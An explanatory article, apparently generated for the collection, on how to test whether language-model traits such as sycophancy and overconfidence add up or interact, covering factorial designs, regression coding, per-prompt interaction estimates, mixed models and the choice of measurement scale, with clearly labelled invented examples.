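# Testing whether language model traits add up or interact: factorial and response surface experiments

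## What does it mean for two model traits to interact?

In research on language models, a trait is a behavioural tendency that an experimenter tries to raise or lower, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), agreeableness, sarcasm or a habit of inventing facts. Researchers often give a model several traits at once. Two traits interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Otherwise they are additive, and their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. The concept comes from the statistics of experiments. Fertiliser, for example, greatly helps corn that gets enough water but does nothing for corn that gets none, so nobody can state its effect without saying how much water the corn got.

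Many studies borrow their traits from the Big Five, the standard description of human personality along five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Others use a wider range of traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) listed 53 in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, including a clinician's empathy, a schoolteacher's patience, evil, sarcasm and hyperbole.

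### Setting a trait and scoring the result

The easiest way to give a model a trait is with a persona prompt, which tells the model what character to take on, for example an assistant who hates to disappoint people. An experimenter can add a second trait by writing another sentence in the prompt.

A steering vector works inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry the intermediate results of the computation. Zeng and colleagues collected answers that showed a trait and answers that did not, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector v. While the model generates its answer, the experimenter adds a scaled copy of v to the activations h at a chosen layer:

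h ← h + αv

The coefficient α sets the steering strength. Zeng and colleagues varied it from 0 (no steering) to 2.5. To steer two traits, the experimenter adds two vectors: h ← h + αv_A + βv_B. The vectors add exactly at that layer, but later layers transform the activations nonlinearly, so the behaviours may not add.

The third method is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. A form that takes less compute trains an adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is a small set of weight changes that the experimenter can add to the model, scale, and sum with other adapters. Here too, the weight changes add exactly, but whether their effects on behaviour also add has to be tested.

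*Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* (Handa, Wu and colleagues) and *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) both set Big Five traits by prompting, steering and fine-tuning. In the second paper, prompting outperformed the other two methods. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) then searched a much wider range of steering coefficients and found that steering beat an established personality prompt in 11 of 14 models. The ranking of the methods is unsettled, and a finding about two traits set by prompting may not hold when the same traits are set by steering.

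Whatever the method, the answers have to be scored. When there are thousands of them, the scorer is usually a judge, a second language model that receives an answer and a description of the trait and returns a number. Zeng and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100; other groups use 1 to 5. A judge can also return yes or no, in which case the response (the measured behaviour) is the share of answers that got a yes. Zeng and colleagues checked their judge by having another model score the same answers for three traits. Both sets of scores changed with steering strength in much the same way, so the scores are good enough to show the rough pattern but are little help with differences of a few points.

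Switching a trait "off" only means leaving it alone, so the model keeps whatever tendency its training gave it, which can be strong. Without steering, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 70 or more out of 100 on at least 24 of the 53 traits.

### The two-by-two example

This example uses made-up percentages and assumes no sampling error. Trait A is eagerness to please and trait B is overconfidence. Each is a factor, something the experimenter sets, with two levels, off and on. The response is the share of answers in which the model endorses a user's false claim.

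| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| **A off** | 10% | 30% |
| **A on** | 30% | 55% |

Each combination of levels is a cell, so this experiment has four cells. In the left column, eagerness to please raises the rate from 10% to 30%. This 20-percentage-point increase is a simple effect, which is the effect of one factor while the other stays at a stated level. In the top row, overconfidence also adds 20 points.

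The additive prediction is the rate that both traits together would produce if their separate effects simply summed. It starts from the baseline and adds each effect once: 10 + 20 + 20 = 50%. The model in the example endorses 55%. The interaction is the gap between the two, which comes directly from the four cells:

55 − 30 − 30 + 10 = +5 percentage points

Adding the two single-trait rates counts the baseline twice, because each 30% already includes the 10% of false claims that the model endorses with no added trait. Someone who forgets to subtract 10 points from the sum would expect 60% and wrongly conclude from the observed 55% that the traits dampen each other.

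The interaction between two traits, A and B, is symmetric. Let y₀ be the baseline rate, y_A and y_B the rates with only one trait on, and y_AB the rate with both on. The effect of A is y_AB − y_B when B is on and y_A − y₀ when B is off. The interaction is the first effect minus the second, which is y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀. Starting from the effect of B gives the same expression, so "A strengthens the effect of B" and "B strengthens the effect of A" mean the same thing.

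If the first three cells stay at 10%, 30% and 30%, the fourth decides the pattern.

| Pattern | Rate with both on | Effect of A when B is on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | +20 points | 0 |
| Above-additive | 55% | +25 points | +5 points |
| Below-additive | 40% | +10 points | −10 points |
| Below-additive with a reversed sign | 20% | −10 points | −30 points |

The last row is the most worrying, because a trait that raises the rate on its own lowers it when the other trait is present. A reversal can apply to only one of the two traits, although the interaction is always the same for both. For example, if the rate is 10% with neither trait, 30% with A alone, 60% with B alone and 50% with both, A adds 20 points on its own but subtracts 10 when B is present, while B raises the rate with or without A. The interaction is −30 points. All these labels assume that effects are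 measured in percentage points, and a different scale can change which label applies.

Some measured effects are below-additive. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much a model's answers shifted when a prompt contained two cues about the user's identity, and compared this with the sum of the shifts from each cue alone. In three models, the shift from both cues together was only about two-thirds of that sum. The cues described the user rather than the model's character, but the same comparison applies to model traits.

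Whether traits add or interact determines how many combinations a developer has to test. A list of 53 traits has 1,378 pairs and about nine quadrillion on-off combinations. If traits add, measuring 54 cells (the baseline and each trait alone) is enough to predict every combination, and a developer who has tested sycophancy and overconfidence separately can predict their joint effect. If traits do not add, the developer has to test the combinations that users will meet, because two traits that each pass a safety threshold may fail it together. Anyone who wants a particular mixture of traits has the same problem. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that success in steering single traits does not establish how to reach a joint target. In its experiments, the single-trait directions captured only part of the structure of the joint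 directions.

### Crosstalk and correlation

Two other findings are often mistaken for interaction. One is crosstalk, a change in the score for one trait caused by an intervention aimed at another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge scores overconfidence at 20 out of 100 with no steering, 35 with the vector for eagerness to please, 70 with the vector for overconfidence, and 85 with both. The vector for eagerness to please has crosstalk, because it adds 15 points to the overconfidence score, but the interaction is zero, because it adds the same 15 points whether or not the other vector is on. If the four scores were instead 20, 20, 70 and 50, the vector for eagerness to please would have no crosstalk when used alone, but the interaction would be −20.

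Steering studies report a lot of crosstalk. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama-3-8B up and down on one Big Five trait at a time and had a judge score all five from 1 to 5. The openness score differed by 3.1 points between steering openness up and steering it down, and the neuroticism score differed by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. After they made the five trait vectors orthogonal (at right angles, with no overlap), the differences were still 2.9 and 3.0. Bhandari and colleagues call these effects "cross-trait interactions", but they never steered two traits together, which is the fourth cell needed to compute an interaction.

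Other groups find less leakage. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness changed its carelessness score only 18% as much as its nervousness score, although the vectors for the two traits were positively correlated. This result covers only one pair of traits, chosen for its correlation. Blas and colleagues' leakage measure covers all five traits and ranges from at least 0.4 in Qwen3-8B to 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. But it is an average of correlations, so it shows how closely the other traits follow the target as the steering coefficient grows, not how far they move.

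Correlation in a population is different again, since it describes which traits tend to occur together in a group of people or models, without any intervention. *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) used Big Five correlations pooled from 212 published tables covering 414,117 people. A model in which the five traits varied independently fitted badly, scoring 0.54 on an index where 1 is perfect, while a model with shared underlying factors scored 0.97. Sociable people also tend to be somewhat more open and less anxious, but we can't infer from this how sociability affects some third behaviour when openness is high.

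### Can uncorrelated traits interact?

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, argue explicitly that uncorrelated traits should not be modelled as interacting. They trained eleven variants of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, such as legal documents or classic literature. They then gave the variants and the original a Big Five questionnaire and related the trait scores to accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests. For each pair of traits, they fitted accuracy as a weighted sum of the two scores. They left out the product of the scores, which would capture an interaction, because they consider the Big Five "empirically orthogonal constructs", meaning uncorrelated, and hold that multiplying independent tendencies is psychologically invalid.

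The premise that the traits are orthogonal is doubtful. The five scales are correlated in the usual questionnaires, although test designers can select items that make them nearly uncorrelated. Blas and colleagues cite it as the consensus that the traits are *not* orthogonal. In this experiment, the scores that Wang and colleagues publish for their twelve models give a correlation of about 0.6 for each pair of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The margin of error is wide with only twelve models, but the scores don't support a correlation of zero.

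Two traits can interact even if they are uncorrelated. Their correlation depends on how often their levels occur together and can be calculated from trait scores alone, whereas their interaction depends on how the response changes when both are present. If an experimenter runs 100 prompts in each of the four cells of the invented example, A and B are exactly uncorrelated, yet their interaction is +5 points. Replacing the 55% with 20% changes the interaction to −30 points, while the correlation stays at zero. The Analysis Factor's *The Difference Between Interaction and Association*, a guide for working researchers, also explains that variables that interact need not be associated. The standard definition in psychology, from Baron and Kenny, is that a moderator is a variable that affects the direction or strength of the relation between a predictor and an outcome. It does not mention correlation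 between the moderator and the predictor.

In *Experiences Build Characters*, two uncorrelated variables appear to interact. Wang and colleagues condensed the five trait scores into principal components, new axes that are uncorrelated by construction, and named the first two expressiveness and social assurance. They report that models scoring high on both or low on both did best, and models with mismatched scores did worse. Adding two separate effects cannot produce this pattern. If it is real, the interaction reverses the sign of an effect, because more expressiveness helps a model with high social assurance and hurts one with low social assurance.

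Psychologists have tested whether personality traits interact in people, with mixed results. Witt, Burke and colleagues (2002), in *The Interactive Effects of Conscientiousness and Agreeableness on Job Performance*, predicted that conscientiousness would improve job performance more in agreeable workers than in disagreeable ones, and found this in five of seven samples. Bradburn and Ryan (2020) tested that pair of traits and three others in large datasets from many organisations, and generally did not find the predicted interactions. In German survey data, Runst and Thomä (2022), in *Resilient entrepreneurs?*, found that agreeableness made people more likely to become self-employed only if they were also highly extraverted.

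Wang and colleagues could have given a better reason for leaving out the product term, namely that twelve models are very few for estimating an interaction. But that would justify only making no claim about whether the traits add, whereas a weighted sum of two scores assumes that they do.

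## How is an interaction estimated from a factorial experiment?

An experimenter who changes one trait at a time never runs the cell with both traits on. In the running example (10% with neither trait, 30% with either one alone, 55% with both), the experimenter would not measure the 55% rate, and collecting more answers in the other three cells could not make up for it. A full factorial design includes every combination of the factors' levels.

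The case for these designs comes from Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. Ronald Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, rejected as wholly mistaken the usual advice that field trials should ask Nature one question at a time. He wrote that Nature, if asked a single question, "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed". Frank Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, quoted the passage and illustrated the problem with an imaginary dispute. One researcher spends three years measuring how a crop responds to nitrogen, always using the variety that looked best at the start. A colleague then finds a better variety, and nobody knows whether the nitrogen results apply to it. The colleague's results may not hold at other levels of nitrogen either, because they all come from one level. Testing every variety at every level of nitrogen would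 have settled the dispute.

Yates also reported real data from peas, with six plots for each treatment. The total yield was 317.3 pounds without fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. Someone who gave every plot potash and varied only the nitrogen would have concluded that nitrogen has little effect.

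A factorial design also uses each answer to estimate the effects of both traits. With 100 answers in each of the four cells, the average effects of eagerness to please and overconfidence are each estimated from all 400 answers, 200 with the trait and 200 without. If the traits turn out to interact, these averages are less useful and each simple effect is estimated from only 200 answers, but the experimenter knows about the interaction.

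### One regression, two codings

A regression can describe all four cells:

y = b₀ + b_A x_A + b_B x_B + b_AB x_A x_B

Here y is the response, and x_A and x_B are numbers that stand for the levels of the two traits. With four coefficients for four cells, the equation reproduces the cell averages exactly. The coefficients depend on which numbers stand for "off" and "on". Some researchers use 0 and 1 (treatment coding or dummy coding), others −1 and +1 (effect coding or sum coding). In the running example, the coefficients are:

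| Coefficient | 0/1 coding | −1/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 10, the baseline | 31.25, the mean of the four cells |
| b_A | 20, the effect of A with B off | 11.25, half the main effect of A |
| b_B | 20, the effect of B with A off | 11.25, half the main effect of B |
| b_AB | 5, the interaction | 1.25, a quarter of the interaction |

The meaning of b_A depends on the coding because b_A is the effect of a one-unit increase in x_A when x_B is zero and the last two terms of the equation vanish. In 0/1 coding, zero means that B is off, so b_A is a simple effect, 20 points. In −1/+1 coding, zero lies halfway between off and on, so b_A reflects the average of A's two simple effects, (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5 points, which is the main effect of A. The coefficient is half the main effect because going from off to on is a step of two units. Coding the levels as −½ and +½ avoids the halving and gives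 22.5 for each main effect and 5 for the interaction.

The choice of coding can change the effect a results table shows for a factor. The tutorial *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) analysed the same simulated data with both codings. The averages at the two levels of factor B were 10 and 20 at the first level of factor A, and 10 and 40 at the second. With 0/1 coding, the coefficient for A was exactly zero, because A made no difference while B was at its baseline. With −1/+1 coding, A had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.040). The test of the interaction gave p = 0.040 both times. Not Stats Chat's *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) explains that recoding only rewrites the same two models, one with the interaction and one without, so it cannot make an interaction easier to detect.

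The statistical language R uses 0/1 coding by default, so many published "main effects" are really simple effects. CADIO's *What is gained by using effect coding rather than dummy coding*, a guide for behavioural scientists, advises against calling them main effects. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), an evaluation of AI raters in medicine, used 0/1 coding and let the scoring protocol interact with five other factors. Its coefficient for the protocol is therefore a simple effect, the effect when all five are at their reference levels, which include a Qwen-3.5 rater with a lenient character. The protocol's effect may be different for a stricter rater.

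The size of a published interaction also depends on the convention used. *Notes on the Summary Tables* (Rothamsted Research, 1936) records that Rothamsted defined the interaction as the full difference between the two simple effects until its report for 1935, when it began halving that difference. So the same four rates can give an interaction of 5, 2.5 or 1.25 points. Here "interaction" always means the full difference, which is 5 points in this example.

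An additive prediction has to use the simple effects, each measured from the baseline, rather than the main effects. In the example, the main effects sum to 22.5 + 22.5 = 45 points, which is exactly the joint effect, 55 − 10. Yates noted that this always happens with two factors, whatever the interaction, because each main effect already includes half of it. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the main effects will therefore always make the factors look additive, even when they interact.

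### Three or more traits

With a third trait, the regression gains a coefficient for C, one for each new pair, and one for the product of all three codes. Suppose that C is warmth and that the eight cells have these invented rates:

| Traits on | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate** | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 55% | 46% | 44% | 75% |

The separate effects are 20, 20 and 10 points, so the additive prediction for all three traits is 60%. The observed rate is 15 points higher. The rate for A and B together exceeds its own additive prediction by 5 points, the rate for A and C by 6, and the rate for B and C by 4. These excesses add up to the whole 15 points, so the three-way interaction is zero.

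In 0/1 coding, the algebra is short:

y₁₁₁ − (y₀₀₀ + b_A + b_B + b_C) = b_AB + b_AC + b_BC + b_ABC

The left side is the total departure from additivity, and the right side shows that it contains every two-way interaction as well as the three-way one. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, give the same decomposition for the joint effect of three mutations. To isolate the three-way interaction, an experimenter needs all eight cells:

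b_ABC = y₁₁₁ − y₁₁₀ − y₁₀₁ − y₀₁₁ + y₁₀₀ + y₀₁₀ + y₀₀₁ − y₀₀₀

The three-way interaction is the interaction between A and B when C is on, minus the interaction between A and B when C is off. If the rate with all three traits were 60% instead of 75%, the total departure from additivity would be zero, but the three-way interaction would be −15 points and would cancel the sum of the three pairwise interactions.

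The two quantities also behave differently in real data. *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli* (Tekin, White and colleagues, 2018) measured how bacteria grew under thousands of combinations of up to five antibiotics. The paper calls the total departure the "net" interaction, and the part that requires every drug in the combination the "emergent" interaction. Its no-interaction prediction multiplies the drugs' effects instead of adding them, but the distinction is the same. As the number of drugs increased, net interactions shifted towards synergy (a stronger joint effect than predicted) and emergent interactions towards antagonism (a weaker one). A developer needs the total departure to tell whether the single-trait results predict one particular combination, and the three-way interaction to tell whether testing every pair is enough.

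The coding of the levels matters more with three traits because it also affects the two-way interactions. In 0/1 coding, b_AB is the interaction between A and B with C off, while in −1/+1 coding it reflects the average over C off and C on. In the 60% version of the example, A and B have an interaction of +5 points when C is off and −10 when C is on, which averages −2.5, so b_AB is positive in 0/1 coding and negative in −1/+1 coding. Only the highest-order interaction is certain to have the same sign in both codings.

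With k traits, there are 2ᵏ cells and 2ᵏ coefficients, one for each possible set of traits. In 0/1 coding, the coefficient for a set is the cell with exactly those traits on, minus the cells with one of them off, plus the cells with two off, and so on with alternating signs. Five traits need 32 cells and give a baseline, 5 single effects, 10 two-way interactions and 16 higher-order interactions. Poelwijk and colleagues warn that higher-order interactions can exist even when there are no two-way interactions. Beyond a handful of traits, a full factorial needs too many cells to be practical, so experimenters use reduced designs.

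### The recommended analysis: one interaction per prompt

The cell averages give the size of the interaction but not its uncertainty. Prompts differ a lot in how readily they lead a model to endorse a false claim, and these differences can swamp an interaction of a few points. The simplest remedy is to compare each prompt with itself:

1. Run every prompt in all four cells and change nothing except the traits.
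2. If there are several answers per prompt in a cell, average them.
3. For each prompt, compute d = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀, where the first digit is the level of A and the second the level of B.
4. Take the mean of the d values as the estimate of the interaction. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

The next table does this for six invented prompts with 200 answers each per cell. The averages match the running example.

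| Prompt | Neither (y₀₀) | A only (y₁₀) | B only (y₀₁) | Both (y₁₁) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 15% | 30% | +5 |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 20% | 50% | +10 |
| 3 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | 35% | 30% | 65% | +10 |
| 5 | 15% | 40% | 40% | 60% | −5 |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | 50% | 85% | +10 |
| **Mean** | 10% | 30% | 30% | 55% | +5 |

The six values of d have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 6.3/√6 = 2.6 points. With six prompts, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, from −1.6 to +11.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with additive traits, but also with an interaction twice as large as the estimate. This example uses six prompts to show the arithmetic, but a real experiment needs many more.

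Reusing the same six prompts in every cell makes the standard error 2.6 points. It would be 11.8 points if the experimenter had written six different prompts for each cell and got the same 24 rates. Reuse helps because each prompt's general level, such as prompt 6's high rates and prompt 1's low rates across all cells, cancels out when the experimenter computes d.

This cancellation requires all four rates. If a content filter blocks a prompt in one cell, that prompt has no d. The experimenter then has to drop it from the other cells, so that all four contain the same prompts, and report how many prompts were dropped. Unequal cells also make the estimated effects depend on each other. Landsheer and van den Wittenboer (2015), in *Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect*, simulated 34 unequal divisions of 120 subjects and compared two standard corrections for the imbalance.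 When there was an interaction, one of the corrections detected a main effect much more often in some divisions than in others.

### Analysis of variance and mixed models

Many papers report an analysis of variance (ANOVA) instead. It divides the variation in the scores into parts for A, B, their interaction and noise, and tests each effect with F, the ratio of the variation due to the effect to the variation due to noise. In a repeated-measures ANOVA, which accounts for the reuse of prompts, F for the interaction is (mean d / standard error)² = (5/2.58)² = 3.75. This is the same test as the prompt-by-prompt analysis, so it gives the same p-value, 0.11. An ordinary ANOVA of the 24 rates ignores which prompt each rate came from and gives F = 0.18.

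Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, used a full factorial to test 72 ways of showing GPT-5 a microscope slide, crossing three magnifications, four image sizes, three numbers of images, and two ways of combining the images. Every configuration used the same slides, which violates the independence that an ordinary ANOVA assumes. They therefore used the ANOVA only to rank the factors by how much variation they explained, and did not test for significance. They could have tested interactions by computing them separately for each slide, although with 20 slides per task they would have detected only large ones.

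A mixed model is a regression in which some coefficients vary from prompt to prompt:

y = (b₀ + u₀) + (b_A + u_A) x_A + (b_B + u_B) x_B + (b_AB + u_AB) x_A x_B + e

The b's are averages over all prompts, the u's are one prompt's deviations from those averages, and e is the remaining noise. When the data are complete, as they are for the six prompts, the estimate of b_AB in 0/1 coding is again the mean of d. A mixed model becomes more useful when prompts have missing cells or different numbers of answers, or when the experiment also varies the model or the judge.

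The interaction's standard error depends on which deviations the analyst includes. A common shortcut keeps only u₀, which allows prompts to start from different baselines but assumes that each trait moves all of them equally. On the 24 rates above, this shortcut gives a standard error of 4.3 points instead of 2.6, because the prompts' different reactions to each single trait are counted as noise. The shortcut gives a standard error that is too small if the interaction itself varies between prompts and the analyst fits the model to thousands of individual answers. With only one score per prompt in each cell, no model can separate u_AB from e. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across benchmarks and languages, left out its three-way interaction for this reason. The prompt-by-prompt test is unaffected, because it uses only the combined variation of the two.

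When a model leaves out an interaction, the variation due to that interaction becomes part of the residual. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fitted a mixed model with separate terms for brand, language, provider and prompt but no interactions, and warns that the residual variation includes interactions as well as noise.

When each answer gets a yes or a no, the usual regression is logistic. It has the same right-hand side but predicts the log-odds of a yes, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of a yes:

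log(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + b_A x_A + b_B x_B + b_AB x_A x_B

In the running example, 0/1 coding gives b₀ = −2.20, b_A = b_B = 1.35 and b_AB = −0.30 in log-odds. The interaction is negative because the joint rate would be 62% if the effects added up in log-odds, but the observed rate is 55%. The same four rates give a positive interaction in percentage points. Yates cautioned that the additive law is "provisionally imposed by the statistician and is not implicit in the data". The experimenter therefore has to choose the scale before looking at the results, and report it.

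A logistic mixed model adds the prompt deviations to this equation. It can use data from prompt 1, even though that prompt's interaction cannot be calculated separately in log-odds because its baseline rate of 0% has no finite log-odds. For an interaction in percentage points, the mean of d is easier to check and does not depend on a fitted curve.

Whichever statistical model is used, it is worth checking that the interaction doesn't depend on a single prompt or language model. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how well language models infer implied meaning, found an interaction between a language model's origin and the test language, with a coefficient of 0.50. Leaving out each of the eight language models in turn gave coefficients from 0.38 to 0.61, all statistically significant. The same check on the six invented prompts gives interactions from 4 to 7 points.

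### "Significant with B on but not with B off"

A significant effect of A with B on and a nonsignificant effect with B off do not show that A works only in the presence of B. Researchers often draw this conclusion from the two separate tests instead of estimating the interaction. The blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives an example with two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

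Even a large gap between two p-values can be weak evidence that the effects differ. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.2, which few people would take seriously, with p = 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. If two identical experiments produced these p-values, their estimates would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

The reverse mistake is possible too. Suppose that A raises the rate by 15 points with B on and lowers it by 15 with B off, each with a standard error of 10. Neither effect is significant, but they differ by 30 points, which is 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. (The √(10² + 10²) formula assumes that the two effects come from separate sets of prompts. When the prompts are the same, the standard error has to come from the d values.)

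Yates's pea experiment illustrates both the fallacy and the danger of varying one factor at a time. The response to nitrogen was significant only without potash, and the harm from potash was significant only with nitrogen, yet the interaction of −28.2 pounds was not significant. Yates recommended using the average response to each fertiliser unless a series of experiments showed the same interaction, but he noted that an interaction may exist without being significant. Reporting a confidence interval is therefore better than concluding "no interaction", because the interval shows how large an interaction is still consistent with the data.

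Ninety years later the mistake is still common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differs between the sexes. Only 48 supported the claim with a valid comparison, while 111 tested males and females separately and compared the significance levels. Another 18 made the claim even though their interaction test was not significant. The same error is easy to make in experiments with two traits, because it is natural to report the effect of one trait separately for each setting of the other.

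A significant interaction can also be misread. *Interaction effect*, a review of neuroscience papers, describes a tendency to interpret an interaction by only comparing individual cells. For example, comparing the cell with both traits (55%) to the cell with A alone (30%) gives only the simple effect of B when A is present.

### Reading an interaction plot

An interaction plot puts the levels of one trait on the horizontal axis and the response on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each level of the other trait. If the traits are additive, the lines are parallel. In the running example, with A on the horizontal axis, the line for B off rises from 10% to 30%, and the line for B on rises more steeply, from 30% to 55%. The interaction is the difference between the two rises, 25 − 20 = 5 percentage points.

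Whether the plotted lines cross can depend on which trait is on the horizontal axis. In the earlier example, the rates were 10% for neither trait, 30% for A alone, 60% for B alone and 50% for both. With A on the axis, one line rises from 10% to 30% and the other falls from 60% to 50%, so they never meet. With B on the axis, the lines run from 10% to 60% and from 30% to 50%, so they cross. Drawing both versions shows which trait's effect changes sign.

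When all cells share the same prompts, error bars on the four points are a poor guide to the uncertainty in the interaction, because they include differences between prompts that cancel out in d. For the six invented prompts, the standard error is 8.0 points for the cell with both traits and 2.6 points for the interaction. A second plot, with one dot for each prompt's d and the mean with its confidence interval, shows the interaction's uncertainty directly. The dots also show whether the interaction appears in most prompts or comes from a few extreme ones.

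## What can create a false interaction or hide a real one?

The running example has an interaction of +5 percentage points but −0.30 in log-odds, and both are correct. So the choice of scale can create an interaction, remove it or change its sign, even in a faultless experiment. Flaws in the judge, side effects of the intervention and a badly chosen baseline can do the same.

### Four predictions for the same cell

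The additive prediction for the cell with both traits on depends on the scale. It is 50% if the effects add in percentage points and 62% if they add in log-odds. The predictions differ because log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A one-point change near 10% is almost three times as large in log-odds as one near 50%, so the log-odds step that raises the rate from 10% to 30% would raise it from 30% to 62%, which is 32 points instead of 20.

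Another rule treats the traits as independent causes, each of which may or may not turn a given answer into an endorsement. With neither trait, 90% of answers don't endorse the false claim. With A, 70% don't, so A leaves 70/90 = 78% of those answers unchanged. B does the same. If the two act independently, the share that neither trait changes is 90% × 0.78 × 0.78 = 54%, which leaves 46% endorsements. In general:

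1 − p_AB = (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) / (1 − p₀)

Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence. It predicts 4 points less than the simple sum because an answer that each trait would have changed on its own can only change once. (Dose additivity, an alternative rule from pharmacology, requires traits with graded strengths and is discussed again under response surfaces.) Finally, a multiplicative rule predicts 90% for both traits together, because each trait alone triples the rate.

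| What "no interaction" means | Predicted rate with both traits | The observed 55% is |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios multiply | 90% | below |
| Log-odds add | 62% | below |
| Percentage points add | 50% | above |
| The traits are independent causes | 46% | above |

### Which interactions survive a change of scale?

Loftus (1978) gave the classic treatment of this problem in *On interpretation of interactions*, a paper on human memory. He argued that the probability of a correct answer matters only for what it reveals about something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information. He took an invented experiment in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in the other, and drew four curves that could link quality to probability. All four were order-preserving, meaning that higher quality always gave a higher probability. With two of the curves, the difference in forgetting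 was also present in the underlying quality. With the third it vanished, and with the fourth it reversed.

If an experimenter knows only that the link preserves order, a crossover is the only kind of interaction that says anything about the underlying quantity. In a crossover, one factor's effect changes sign. Take the earlier example with rates of 10% for neither trait, 30% for A alone, 60% for B alone and 50% for both, and let f be any order-preserving change of scale. The interaction on the new scale is

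[f(50) − f(60)] − [f(30) − f(10)]

The first bracket is always negative and the second always positive, so the interaction is negative whatever f is. In the running example, however, a change of scale can remove the interaction. A scale that assigns 0 to a rate of 10%, 1 to 30% and 2 to 55% preserves the order of the rates and makes the traits exactly additive. Likewise, traits that add up on one scale may interact on another.

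Knowing the rough shape of the link sometimes helps to show whether an interaction is real. Loftus showed that if the curve only flattens towards the top, an interaction whose lines spread apart at higher rates must be real, because the flattening would have pushed them together. This argument doesn't apply to the running example, even though its lines spread apart, because the log-odds curve is S-shaped. It steepens between 10% and 50%, which would spread the lines by itself. Loftus concluded that for S-shaped links, only crossovers can safely be treated as real interactions.

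Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, examined how common removable interactions are in psychology and whether psychologists recognise them. An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale abolishes it. Of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing, only four were clearly nonremovable. Only four of 100 students and academics who answered a questionnaire recognised a removable interaction as such. Wagenmakers and colleagues classed an interaction as borderline if one factor has no effect at one level of the other, as when fertiliser does nothing for unwatered corn. Such interactions are strictly nonremovable, but only if the effect is exactly zero, and a small effect is hard to detect when the response is already near its minimum or maximum.

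*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a quick check in its subtitle, which states that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable. The regression with −1/+1 coding shows why. The simple effects of A are 2(b_A − b_AB) and 2(b_A + b_AB), which have opposite signs only if b_AB is larger than b_A in absolute size. The same holds for B, so there is a crossover exactly when the interaction coefficient is larger in absolute size than at least one of the main-effect coefficients. In the running example, the coefficients are 11.25 for A, 11.25 for B and 1.25 for the interaction, so the interaction fails the check. In the crossover example, they are 2.5 for A, 17.5 for B and −7.5 for the interaction, which passes because 7.5 is larger than 2.5.

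Even a crossover can disappear under a change of scale when the response is an average of judge scores. Applying an increasing transformation to the cell averages keeps them in the same order, but transforming each answer's score before averaging can change the order. For example, a cell in which half the answers score 0 and half score 100 has a higher average than a cell in which every answer scores 45, but a lower one after taking square roots (5 against 6.7). This can't happen with yes-or-no responses.

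### Choosing a scale in advance

The right scale depends on the claim the experimenter wants to make. A developer who needs to know how many false claims the model will endorse should use percentage points, because each point is one more bad answer per hundred. An experimenter making a claim about an underlying inclination to agree, inferred from yes-or-no answers, should use a scale without a floor or ceiling, such as log-odds, and state that the S-shaped link between the inclination and the probability of a yes is an assumption. Bliss independence suits the narrower question of whether the traits jointly produce endorsements that neither would have caused alone.

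*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* uses a simulated company to show that one dataset can support opposite decisions. A mentoring programme cuts the share of staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. These are reductions of 3.4 and 13.9 points, so a company that wants to keep as many people as possible now should mentor its on-site staff. In log-odds, the programme works better for remote workers. The log-odds result matters more if the company expects the high on-site quitting rate to be temporary. Rohrer and Arslan note that psychologists tend to read the log-odds coefficient and economists the probabilities, and they advise against letting habit decide.

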